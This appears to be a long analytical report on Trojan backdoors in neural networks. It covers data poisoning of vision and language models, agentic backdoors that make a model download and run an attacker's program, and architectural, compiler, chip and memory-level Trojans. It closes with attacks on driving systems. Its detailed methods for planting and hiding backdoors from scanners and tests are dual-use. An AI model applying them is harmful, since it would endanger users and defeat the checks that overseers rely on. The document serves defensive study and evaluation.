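Few companies train a vision network from scratch. Most download one that someone else has trained on a large, general data set, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own smaller data set. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data sets and third-party models it depends on.

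Gu and colleagues tested whether a Trojan survives fine-tuning. They took a US traffic-sign network with a Trojan that made it misread any sign carrying the yellow square. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer unaware of the Trojan might. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one built from a US network without the Trojan. On signs with the yellow square, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's was 70.2%.

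The Trojan had therefore survived in a weakened form. The average drop in accuracy of 25% given in the paper's abstract occurred only after the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. That version was also less accurate on clean signs than the network without the Trojan, which a careful customer might notice. Because retraining removed the original network's labels, the attacker could no longer choose which sign the Swedish network would report, and the trigger only made it less reliable.

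More recent attacks try to exploit fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) proposes a Trojan in a pre-trained vision network that becomes active only after the customer fine-tunes the network. A scan of the downloaded file could therefore miss the Trojan, so the customer would also need to check the fine-tuned network.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In the BadNets experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues describe the attack as succeeding with triggered images making up "only 10%" of the training data, which is still a large share. If an attack always needed a fixed share of the data, larger data sets would offer some protection, because the attacker would have to supply more examples.

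For language models, that protection seems weak. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on the question, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, as is common practice, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

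Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The payload was to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

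The explanation may be that two effects roughly cancel out. More clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments on poisoned text to learn the trigger. This would explain why poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same adjustment.

The pattern also held during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the number needed for an 80% success rate rises from about 30 to about 34. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so these figures are approximate.

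A defender needs to know whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training set. For instance, 250 poisoned examples make up 0.25% of a set of 100,000 but 0.0025% of a set of 10 million.

| | 100,000 examples | 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share that 250 poisoned examples make up | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| Poisoned examples needed if 250 always suffice | 250 | 250 |
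| Poisoned examples needed if the attack requires a 0.25% share | 250 | 25,000 |
| Random examples to inspect for a 95% chance of including one of 250 | about 1,200 | about 120,000 |

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, a larger data set makes the attack no harder but makes random inspection 100 times as much work. The last row also assumes that the inspector recognises a poisoned example on sight, which is doubtful for correctly labelled images.

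Gibberish is an unusually easy payload, so the number 250 shouldn't be read as a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder payload, which was to download and run a program from the attacker. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights to operate a computer through typed commands. When 0.1% of the initial training text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

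That 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as Souly's team needed, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with more poison had an even lower success rate, so chance plays a large part at this level. Hu and colleagues' work shows that a more complex payload can need far more poison, but because they used only one size of data set, it doesn't test whether the necessary amount grows with the amount of clean data.

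### Does the finding apply to vision and control?

Nobody has yet shown that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a Trojan in the networks that recognise road signs or steer machines. Several experiments suggest that image Trojans fail when too small a share of the training data is poisoned. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three types of image trigger failed completely at 0.1% in a model that answers questions about pictures. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%. The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* improved until about 0.9% of the images contained the trigger, then levelled off.

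Either a low share or a low number of poisoned images could explain these failures, because each experiment changed the share within a data set of fixed size, where halving one also halves the other. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) offers limited evidence that clean images make a trigger harder to learn. It tested attacks on vision networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. With 1% of the data poisoned, one attack succeeded more than 88% of the time, while others did no better than chance. The paper attributes failures to the many clean pictures of the target class, trucks, which interfered with learning the trigger. If that holds generally, an attacker would need more poison to make a network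 report a common object than a rare one. Seddik and Seddik's calculation also suggests that clean data interferes. If an attacker keeps to 250 poisoned examples while the data set grows 100-fold, the trigger has to become about 3.2 times stronger, so 250 examples wouldn't quite be enough with an unchanged sticker.

For robots, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports planting a Trojan by replacing five of 500 recorded demonstrations in a simulated task. Each demonstration is a whole sequence of camera images and movements, so even five supply many training examples. Vision networks also typically see each picture many times during training, 600 times in the experiments with trucks. A count of files therefore means something different in each field, so it would be wrong to apply the figure of 250 to a fleet's driving data.

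### Where an attacker can get in

Poisoning scraped data requires the least access. The attacker publishes material and waits for a program to collect it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of one common training collection. The attacker doesn't control whether the collector keeps the material, how often the model sees it, or who labels it. If a contractor corrects the false label on an image of a traffic sign with a trigger sticker, the image works against the attacker, because the network learns to ignore the sticker.

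An employee at a labelling contractor can change the labels but usually not the pictures, so the attack has to work through labels alone or rely on a trigger already in the pictures, such as green paint. Many companies have several people label the same image and compare the results. The others would then outvote a single dishonest labeller, unless the attacker controls the contractor or the software that combines the votes.

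Fleet data come from vehicles already on the road. Anybody can put an object where the cars will record it, but the carmaker's labellers will describe the scene correctly. A roadside attacker therefore has to use poisoned data that works even with correct labels, and can't be sure that the carmaker will select the recording for training.

Some fleets may instead use federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which averages them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) credits Bagdasaryan and colleagues with the first Trojan attack on federated learning. An attacker who controls at least one participating device can poison its data, alter its weight changes directly, or do both. The server cannot check the training examples for poison because they stay on the devices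 to protect privacy. Averaging leaves one device in 1,000 with little influence unless it exaggerates its changes, and the server can limit their size. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that fixed triggers often stop working as the shared network continues training, though some attacks can persist after the attacker stops participating.

Outsourced training gives the attacker the most freedom. A malicious trainer can add any examples, choose λ, and even set weights by hand, as long as the network passes the customer's tests. The customer gains little by keeping a copy of the training data, because the trainer may have used other data too.

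The last route is the code that prepares the training data. Training programs routinely crop, flip and distort images at random, a step called augmentation, so that the network learns to recognise objects under varied conditions. *Flareon* (Qin et al., 2022) describes a small change to augmentation code that adds subtle, motion-like distortions linked to each image's label. The network learns to associate each distortion with a class, so an attacker can later choose the network's answer by applying the matching distortion to an image.

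Flareon changes neither the labels nor the loss, and the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's data or network design. The stored images stay clean, so even a perfect audit of the data set would find nothing. The attacker does need to change code in a library that the victim uses, and the thief of Ultralytics' publishing rights had that kind of access for several hours. But a reviewer can compare the code with a trusted version, which is far easier than checking ten million images. Flareon also seems better suited to attackers who can alter the digital image than to someone at the roadside, because it is difficult to produce a precise distortion across a whole image only by placing objects in front of a camera.

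### What makes an attack fail

Cleaning the training data can remove much of the poison. *FLARE* (2024), a method for cleaning image collections, reduced the success rates of six attacks from between 98% and 100% to below 6%. The highest remaining rate, 5.86%, was close to the 5.26% that the same trigger achieved against a network with no Trojan, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 93%. But two other cleaning methods in the same comparison left one of the attacks, WaNet, with a success rate above 94%, and a carmaker can't know in advance which kind of attack it faces. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning the data by comparing it with a set of verified examples, so its protection depends partly on obtaining examples that can be trusted.

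Text is harder to clean. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents that stated the attacker's rule as fact. Poison that imitated conversations with the model was easier to recognise but much weaker, at 3.2% against 92.7% for the documents when the file path was the trigger. A filter for suspicious conversations would therefore have caught the less dangerous kind.

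Later training on clean data can weaken a Trojan. The attack's success rate fell slowly when Souly and colleagues continued the initial training without poison. It dropped almost to zero when they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with about 100,000 clean examples. In another test, the payload was to answer in German. Training on at least 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, cut the success rate to below 30%. But those examples countered the payload directly, and a defender who doesn't know the payload wouldn't know which examples to write.

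The Trojans planted by Hu and colleagues survived further training better. Their success rate was low after the initial training because the model hadn't yet learned the format of its instructions. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the success rate with the file path rose to 92.0%. After two further stages of clean training, it was 92.7%. So a customer can't assume that fine-tuning removes a Trojan, and a test that finds nothing before fine-tuning may find a Trojan afterwards.

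For cars and robots, the camera is a further obstacle. Gu and colleagues scaled their digital stickers to the size of each sign but had no data on the angle of the signs, so in many training images the sticker didn't look like a real one seen from the side. Distance matters even more. On a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a Post-it note 7.6 centimetres across is about 13 pixels wide from 10 metres away and between two and three pixels wide from 50 metres. Many networks also shrink the image before analysing it. A car that has to start braking 50 metres before the sign may decide to brake before its network can detect the note, and then misread the sign when it is already slowing down.

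An attacker can respond by using a larger trigger or by training the network on triggers at many sizes and angles. The robot and the eggplant show that an everyday object can work as a trigger in front of a real camera, although distances on a tabletop are short and the light is steady. A trigger that doesn't depend on a camera, such as a date, a location or the machine's own state, avoids the problem.

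## Tampering with the architecture, the compiler and the chip

Suppose that a carmaker has checked every training image and trained its network in-house, so the weights are clean. What the car makes of a camera image x still depends on more than the weights:

answer = H(C(A, θ), x).

Here θ stands for the weights and A for the architecture, which sets which calculations the network performs and in what order. The compiler C translates both into instructions, and the chip H runs them on x. Training on clean data protects only θ. An attacker can still plant a Trojan in A, C or H, or change θ after training, while the weights are in the machine's memory.

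| Layer | Who has access | What the attacker changes | What an inspector of the model file sees | Which check could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Whoever designs, publishes or updates the model | Adds a branch to the calculation | The extra branch, but only by reading the structure as well as the weights | Comparing the structure with the intended design |
| Compiler | The compiler's developers, or an intruder on the build server | Adds a branch during translation | Nothing unusual | Comparing the compiled program with the model |
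| Chip | Chip designers, vendors of circuit components, the factory | Adds a small circuit | Nothing unusual, or a few altered weights | Comparing the chip's outputs with those of trusted software, or inspecting the chip |
| Memory | An intruder who can reach the running machine | Overwrites weights after loading | Nothing, because the stored file is unchanged | Checking the weights in memory during operation |

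### Extra branches in the network

An architectural Trojan is a set of extra calculations that detect the trigger and override the network's normal answer. Retraining doesn't remove it, because retraining changes the network's weights but not its structure. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all of a network's weights and trained it again on clean photographs. The architectural Trojan still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary Trojan of the BadNets type, which exists only in the weights, dropped below 2%.

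Anyone who opens the model file can see the structure, but people often overlook the extra part. In a user study by the same team, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. Childress and colleagues consider a change to a single layer the easiest kind to find and remove. An attacker can instead spread the logic over several layers, so no single piece looks malicious. Automated design tools make review harder still because they tend to produce networks with many bypass connections, and one more doesn't stand out.

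Some publicly shared models already contain suspicious structures. The security company Protect AI uses a scanner called Guardian to check models shared on the website Hugging Face. In six months it examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Only some of these findings are suspected architectural Trojans. Nobody has publicly shown that the branches in the flagged files can be activated, so Childress and colleagues call them suspicious rather than confirmed.

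### A second network beside a robot's controller

Most work on architectural Trojans concerns networks that classify images or process text. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) applied the idea to a neural network that drives a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot checks the stock in a shop and returns to a charging station. The network takes the robot's position, heading and destination, and sets the speeds of the left and right wheels, ω_l and ω_r.

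The researchers placed a second network beside the controller. Going by the layer sizes they give, it has about 4,600 weights, compared with about 100,000 in the controller. It receives the same inputs and produces a single number, m, which multiplies both speeds:

ω_l′ = m · ω_l and ω_r′ = m · ω_r.

As long as m stays close to 1, the robot drives as its designers intended. The attack starts when the robot enters a 20-centimetre-wide square at the charging station. In one version, m drops to about 0 and the robot stops roughly 9 centimetres from the charging point, which looks like an ordinary breakdown. In the other, m jumps to about 10 and the wheels turn ten times as fast as the controller commanded.

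Younesi and colleagues measured how well the Trojan stayed within its square by calculating m's average deviation from its normal value, as a share of m's full range.

| Version | Inside the square | Outside the square |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops (m = 0) | 0.901 | 0.011 |
| Robot speeds up (m = 10) | 0.925 | 0.034 |

Because m ranges from 1 to 10, the 0.034 corresponds to an average error of about 0.3 in m, or wheel speeds about 30% off. Since m stayed near 1 for most of the route, much of this error probably arose just outside the square, where the robot would already have been speeding up.

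This trigger would also be easy to discover on site. The robot enters the square whenever it recharges, so q in the earlier formula is close to one for any test in the shop that includes charging. A factory test would miss the Trojan because the trigger is a location in one building. Younesi and colleagues suggest rarer conditions, such as a certain heading combined with a certain destination, but the Trojans they simulated responded only to the square. Their simulation covers only the geometry of the robot's motion, so it doesn't show whether real motors could deliver a tenfold increase in speed.

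The attacker needs no training data and does not change the controller's own weights. They add the second network after training, for example through a tampered update. Younesi and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could do the same, but an auditor would find those more easily. The second network spreads the charging station's coordinates over thousands of weights. A reviewer who compared the structure with the design would still see an unexplained multiplication at the end, but one without the design might mistake it for a speed limiter.

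### A compiler that adds the Trojan

A compiler for neural networks first rewrites the model as a list of basic operations, called an intermediate representation, then merges and rearranges them to suit a particular chip. ImpNet, an attack that Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2024, inserts the Trojan at this stage, so everything the developer wrote is clean, as with Thompson's compiler. According to Childress and colleagues, the tampered compiler adds a detector for a very specific pattern of bits in the input and a branch that runs only when the detector finds that pattern. Accuracy on clean inputs stays the same, and a defender can't detect or reconstruct the trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled program.

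Testing has almost no chance of finding an exact bit pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger fixes 64 bits and that each bit of an ordinary input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An input then matches by accident with probability

q = 2^(−64),

or about 1 in 18 billion billion. But this precision also makes the attack hard to use at the roadside. Noise in the camera and small changes in the light alter individual bits from one frame to the next, so a sticker could hardly produce the exact pattern. A trigger of this kind seems better suited to data that reach a machine as a file, such as a medical scan or a map update.

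An inspector can't find the Trojan in the model file, because the Trojan doesn't exist until the compiler has run. A defender would have to compare the compiled program with the model and account for every branch. This is difficult because a compiler that hasn't been tampered with also changes the structure to make the program faster. A mathematical proof could in principle show that the program and the model behave identically, but Childress and colleagues report that such methods are hard to apply to large networks, particularly when the compiled structure differs from the original.

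Attackers can also tamper with the tools that convert a model from one file format to another. The survey cites scans that found dormant branches in models whose original designs were harmless, because a tampered tool had added the branches during export. An inspector who read only the developer's source code would have missed them. It is therefore safer to inspect the last readable version before compilation than the first version.

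### A chip that swaps the weights

Cars and medical devices often run their neural networks on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for the arithmetic that these networks need. Several companies usually contribute to its design and manufacture. A chip firm may buy ready-made circuit blocks from specialist vendors, combine them and send the finished design to another company's factory. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* that any of these parties could add a Trojan, as could someone who intercepted the design files.

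The people who make an accelerator usually don't know which network it will run, and often nobody has trained that network yet. This is a practical problem for the attacker. The researchers, at the Technical University of Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, solved it by making the Trojan programmable.

1. During design or manufacture, the attacker adds a circuit that can replace selected weights as they enter the accelerator. It does nothing at first.
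2. Once the product is in use, the attacker extracts the network from a device and works out which few weights to change.
3. The attacker loads the new values into the circuit, perhaps through an update or during a visit to a workshop. The chip then uses them whenever it runs that network.

An attacker could build the circuit into every car of a model and activate it only in a chosen few. Different people could also carry out the steps without knowing much about one another's work.

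For their demonstration, Warnecke and colleagues modified a commercial accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The network recognised German traffic signs, and the payload made it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. The trigger was a square patch a quarter as wide as the picture. They assumed the attacker has no access to the training data, so they worked out the new weights using 30 photographs of stop signs taken in their own city.

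Replacing 30 weights gave an attack success rate of 78.15%. Replacing more raised it to about 83%, where it levelled off. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. Accuracy on clean images was about 94%, compared with 97.43% for the original network in software. But the original network lost just as much accuracy when the researchers converted its weights to the accelerator's less precise number format, so the drop would give a buyer no reason to suspect tampering.

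The attack replaces the network inside the chip, so nobody needs to alter the model file after training. An inspector sees the genuine network in the file, and a cryptographic check confirms that the file is unaltered.

### A Trojan split between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan split between the network and the chip. The attacker is a manufacturer that builds a custom chip and installs the customer's network on it. The manufacturer adjusts up to three of the network's neurons to respond unusually strongly to the trigger. On its own, the altered network still classifies triggered images correctly. When a circuit in the chip detects the neurons' strong response, a second circuit forces the answer the attacker wants.

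The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), small pictures of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The ranges cover the different network designs they used.

| Data set | Attack success without the altered chip | With the altered chip, one neuron | With the altered chip, three neurons |
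|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

Two Trojan scanners, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing in any of these networks. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that changes the network's answer, and no such pattern exists until the network runs on the altered chip. MNTD looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, and changes to so few neurons don't create a detectable one. Fine-tuning didn't remove the Trojans either, even when the defender had examples with the real trigger, because the network already labelled those examples correctly and the training had no errors to correct.

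The added circuits would take up no more than 0.1% of the chip's area. They would increase power use by up to 3.4% in the smallest accelerator and by 0.05% or less in the other two. Amgain and colleagues argue that differences this small can't be distinguished from the normal variations between chips. However, the figures are estimates from chip-design software, and measurements on a manufactured chip might differ.

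A circuit can also count, so it could stay inactive until the network has processed a certain number of images, and a car would fail only after a certain mileage. If that mileage lies beyond the end of testing, q is zero. A circuit could also require two conditions at once, such as a particular sign in fog. In a small experiment with two patches, neither patch had any effect alone, but together they worked every time.

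### Testing the model on the chip that will run it

A network can pass every test on a developer's computer and still misbehave in the car. Defenders therefore have to test the compiled model on the hardware that will run it, and how much they learn depends on what they measure.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same network running in trusted software. With their Trojan, this might work even if no test image contains the trigger. The replaced weights are also used for ordinary signs, so some of the network's scores for the possible answers should shift slightly. Testers would need to compare these scores, because the top-scoring sign will usually be the same. A discrepancy would show that something was wrong but wouldn't identify the trigger. The researchers say that suitable methods for this kind of combined test don't yet exist.

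The circuits in HAMLOCK don't change the network's scores until the trigger appears, so ordinary images wouldn't expose them. The adjusted neurons might reveal the attack, because in the experiments the adjustment lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet and up to 0.4 points on handwritten digits. A customer who trained the network can look for such a drop by comparing the finished device with the original, but an engineer could easily attribute it to the conversion for the chip. A customer who downloaded a network that already contained the altered neurons would have no clean original for comparison.

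Amgain and colleagues also tested two detectors on the complete system, with the altered network running on the altered chip. Both detectors are designed to recognise triggered images from inputs and outputs alone, and both did little better than guessing. They also mostly missed an ordinary Trojan included for comparison, so the failure may be due more to these detectors than to HAMLOCK. Testing on the real hardware is necessary, but a tester who doesn't happen to produce the trigger can still miss the Trojan.

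Inspecting the chip itself doesn't require guessing the trigger. Specialists can photograph it layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit, but they must then recognise a few malicious components in a design they don't know. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice and say that even a state couldn't do it for large numbers of chips. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, is more optimistic. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, he says that an effective defence could combine checks on finished chips with monitoring of the network's internal behaviour while it runs. Warnecke and colleagues accept that such monitoring may help, but warn that it sacrifices much of the speed the accelerator was meant to provide.

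An easier precaution against the Berlin Trojan is to change the order in which the weights enter the chip, so that the Trojan's circuit can't find the ones it is supposed to replace. This stops the payload, but the Trojan stays in the chip and the chip's owner never learns it is there.

### Changing the weights in memory

Attackers who can reach a running machine can overwrite a model's weights after they are loaded, without altering the chip. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. After the tampering, a chatbot told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, the researchers greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

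The attack took less than a minute, but it works only if certain security settings are switched off. The attacker also generally has to be on a network that can reach one of two helper computers in the data centre: a data processing unit, which handles traffic and storage for the servers, or a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators manage a server remotely. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about everything in the scenarios, and that strong memory protection can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist, but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

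The two positions are compatible. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them and described the method as essentially the same as other attacks through direct access to memory. Eclypsium added evidence that attackers can use a known weakness to quietly change a model's advice. Operators leave such openings. Another researcher had disclosed several flaws in baseboard management controllers that summer.

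The demonstration involved chatbots on servers, so it is weak evidence about a network stored inside a car or an infusion pump. It would be more relevant to a device that sends its data to a server for analysis. It was also a live intrusion rather than a supply-chain attack, and the report doesn't mention a trigger. But an intruder who can write any weights into memory could also write ones that contain a Trojan. Reloading the model from its clean file would normally remove them, unless the intruder had kept access elsewhere. In 2019, Eclypsium described flaws that let attackers hide code in a management controller, where it survives reinstalling the operating system.

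Checking the file before loading it misses this attack, so the defender has to examine the memory while the model is running. NVIDIA says a tool it sells for its data-centre processors does this continuously without slowing the model.

Researchers have also planted Trojans by disturbing memory. TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* reports on OneFlip, an attack from George Mason University that alters a stored weight while the network is in use, but it describes the attack as challenging to execute and the research as more theoretical than practical. Warnecke and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single bit by a similar method could take days.

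### How likely these attacks are

Most of these attacks are open to fewer people than data poisoning is, because few can alter the design of a particular accelerator. The Berlin attack also requires access to the product after delivery. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could get both kinds of access. A chip suits such an attacker because it goes into many products and a software update can't remove the malicious circuit. Tampering with a compiler probably takes less effort, because the attacker may only need to break into one company's build system, as happened at Ultralytics.

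The architecture is the easiest of these layers to attack, because anyone can publish a model with an extra branch and wait for a company to download it.

There is no confirmed public case of anyone using these methods against an AI-controlled car, aircraft or medical device. Amgain and colleagues concede that incidents involving neural network accelerators have not been widely observed. As evidence that hardware tampering is realistic, they cite a reported backdoor in the ProASIC3, a military-grade chip, but that finding is disputed and the chip isn't a neural network accelerator. A manufacturer with a limited budget would do best to start by comparing the structure of every model it receives with the intended design, because this is cheap and covers the layer that the most attackers can reach.

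## Cars and buses

Researchers have planted Trojans in several of the networks that an automated car might use. The experiments range from testing networks on photographs of single road signs to driving a small vehicle, which ran into roadside trees. None used a production car in traffic.

### VillainNet and the claim of vehicle control

A large network is accurate but slow, and a car's computer has limited time and power. One solution is a SuperNet, a single set of weights from which the car can run many networks of different sizes, called subnetworks. A SuperNet can contain up to 10^19 of them. In a storm, when the car drives slowly and visibility is poor, it could switch to a large subnetwork. On a clear day, at higher speed, it could use a small one that produces results faster.

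In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) planted a Trojan that works only while the device is running one chosen subnetwork or a similar one. The subnetworks share weights, so training only the target on poisoned images spread the Trojan to others, many of which gave the attacker's answer to more than half of the triggered images. The researchers therefore trained the other subnetworks to classify triggered images correctly, with more emphasis on the subnetworks that differed most from the target.

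Tests of the attack used two collections of small images, one of German traffic signs and one of everyday objects and animals, with a coloured square as the trigger. On the signs, the attack's success rate in the target subnetwork ranged from 75.0% to 99.6% across 12 combinations of network design and target. It was mostly below 5% in the other subnetworks checked.

To measure how well the Trojan was hidden, the researchers drew 1,000 random subnetworks for each of 12 versions of the attack and counted those that responded unusually strongly to the trigger. A defender picking subnetworks at random would need, on average, between 15 and 250 tries to find a suspicious one, depending on the version. The mean across the 12 versions is 66, hence the claim that checking a SuperNet takes 66 times as much work as checking an ordinary network. A few high values pull the mean up, and for half of the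 versions the figure was below 30.

The search could be harder in practice, because the researchers used the real trigger to recognise suspicious subnetworks. A defender doesn't have the trigger and would need to run a full scan on each subnetwork, which might miss the Trojan. But the search could also be much easier, because a car doesn't need 10^19 subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues expect it to use mainly those with the best accuracy for their speed. A carmaker could restrict it to a short list of subnetworks and scan them all.

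Georgia Tech announced in *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* that VillainNet, once triggered, gives attackers "control of the targeted vehicle", and that they could hold a taxi's passengers hostage by threatening to crash it. The experiments don't support these claims. They involved no vehicle or simulator, and the payload was a wrong label for a picture. A Trojan that mislabels a sign doesn't let an attacker steer the car or send it commands.

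Georgia Tech also describes a taxi in which rain sets off the attack. In the experiments, the coloured square still had to be in the picture, so rain could at most have made the car select the subnetwork containing the Trojan. The university's claim that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI is too broad, because a car without a SuperNet has no subnetworks to hide the Trojan in. Oygenblik and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge a "practical gap" between their experiments and a real attack, which would require detailed knowledge of how a particular car chooses its subnetworks.

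The 99% success rate in the announcement comes from the paper, but it is near the top of the range for traffic signs. Georgia Tech says that checking at 66 times the usual cost isn't feasible. That claim seems doubtful for a carmaker, which would pay for 66 scans of a network and then install it in thousands of cars.

### Trojans in street scenes and video

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of a camera image as road, pavement, car, person and so on. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted Trojans in three such networks trained on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. They tested four kinds of payload.

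| Payload | Example tested | Attack success rate | Possible danger in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object becomes another | Car labelled as person | 91–94% | The planner expects the wrong kind of movement |
| An object disappears | Car labelled as road | 91–94% | The planner drives into the car |
| An object appears from nothing | Road labelled as car | 96–98% | Sudden braking on an empty road |
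| One surface becomes another | Pavement labelled as road | 91–93% | The planner treats the pavement as drivable |

The researchers chose pairs of labels that the networks already treated as similar, which makes the payload easier to learn. Relabelling cars as road had a success rate of 94%, but other pairs worked less well, with rates of 75% for pedestrians, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. The success rate for making a car disappear fell from 94% to 70% when the trigger was somewhere other than on the car.

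One of the three networks, PSPNet, also became worse on clean images. With a Trojan, its score for overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.589 to 0.491 in the worst case. A buyer with a Trojan-free version of the network would probably have noticed the difference. These results come from stored images, so they show what the networks would have sent to a planner but not how a car would have responded.

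*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) traces the error as far as the car's planned path. The researchers attacked a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from a few frames of video. A second network uses that prediction to choose the points the car should drive through. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet. In the poisoned clips, the rider appeared in the first four frames but not in the next four, so the world model learned to predict that such riders vanish. The researchers did not poison the second network's training data.

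| World model and object in view | Object missing from predicted video | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning, yellow-helmeted rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow-helmeted rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The attacker doesn't have to place anything at the roadside, because the cyclist who triggers the Trojan is also its potential victim. But the Trojan is easier to discover because it also responds to things that resemble its trigger. A car that planned an unsafe path around a quarter of the riders in blue would probably alarm its testers in any city with many cyclists.

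The car did not move in this experiment either. Shuai and colleagues used recorded video from a single front camera. They counted a path as unsafe if it continued forward where the car should have given way, but didn't measure collisions. The system also had no radar or lidar that could have detected the missing rider.

### Other cars as the trigger

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that, unlike recorded video, responds to the car's actions. Their driving agent learned from recorded drives in which each action had a score, a method known as offline reinforcement learning. The trigger was a pattern of movement by other cars, such as two cars passing the victim at the same moment. The payload was a sudden left turn or sudden braking.

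The attacker in this scenario works for a company that labels training data. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data by changing the recorded actions and their scores, then ran 100 drives for each combination of map and trigger. With the left turn as payload and the learning method that produced the best driver, the poisoned agent failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of drives with the trigger. Without the trigger, it failed in 0% to 34% of drives, compared with 0% to 23% for an agent trained on clean data.

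The result depended heavily on how the agent learned. On the hardest map, an agent that only imitated the recorded driving failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% of drives without it, so the Trojan had no visible effect on its failure rate.

The first version of the Trojan was also too sensitive. An agent trained to react to two cars also reacted to similar movements, such as a single car passing, and failed in 78% to 100% of those drives. Ordinary traffic would soon have exposed the Trojan. Chen and colleagues then added training drives with similar movements in which the agent behaved correctly. This cut the failure rate for such movements to between 9% and 13% on the two harder maps. It also greatly reduces q in the earlier formula for the chance that testing reveals a Trojan.

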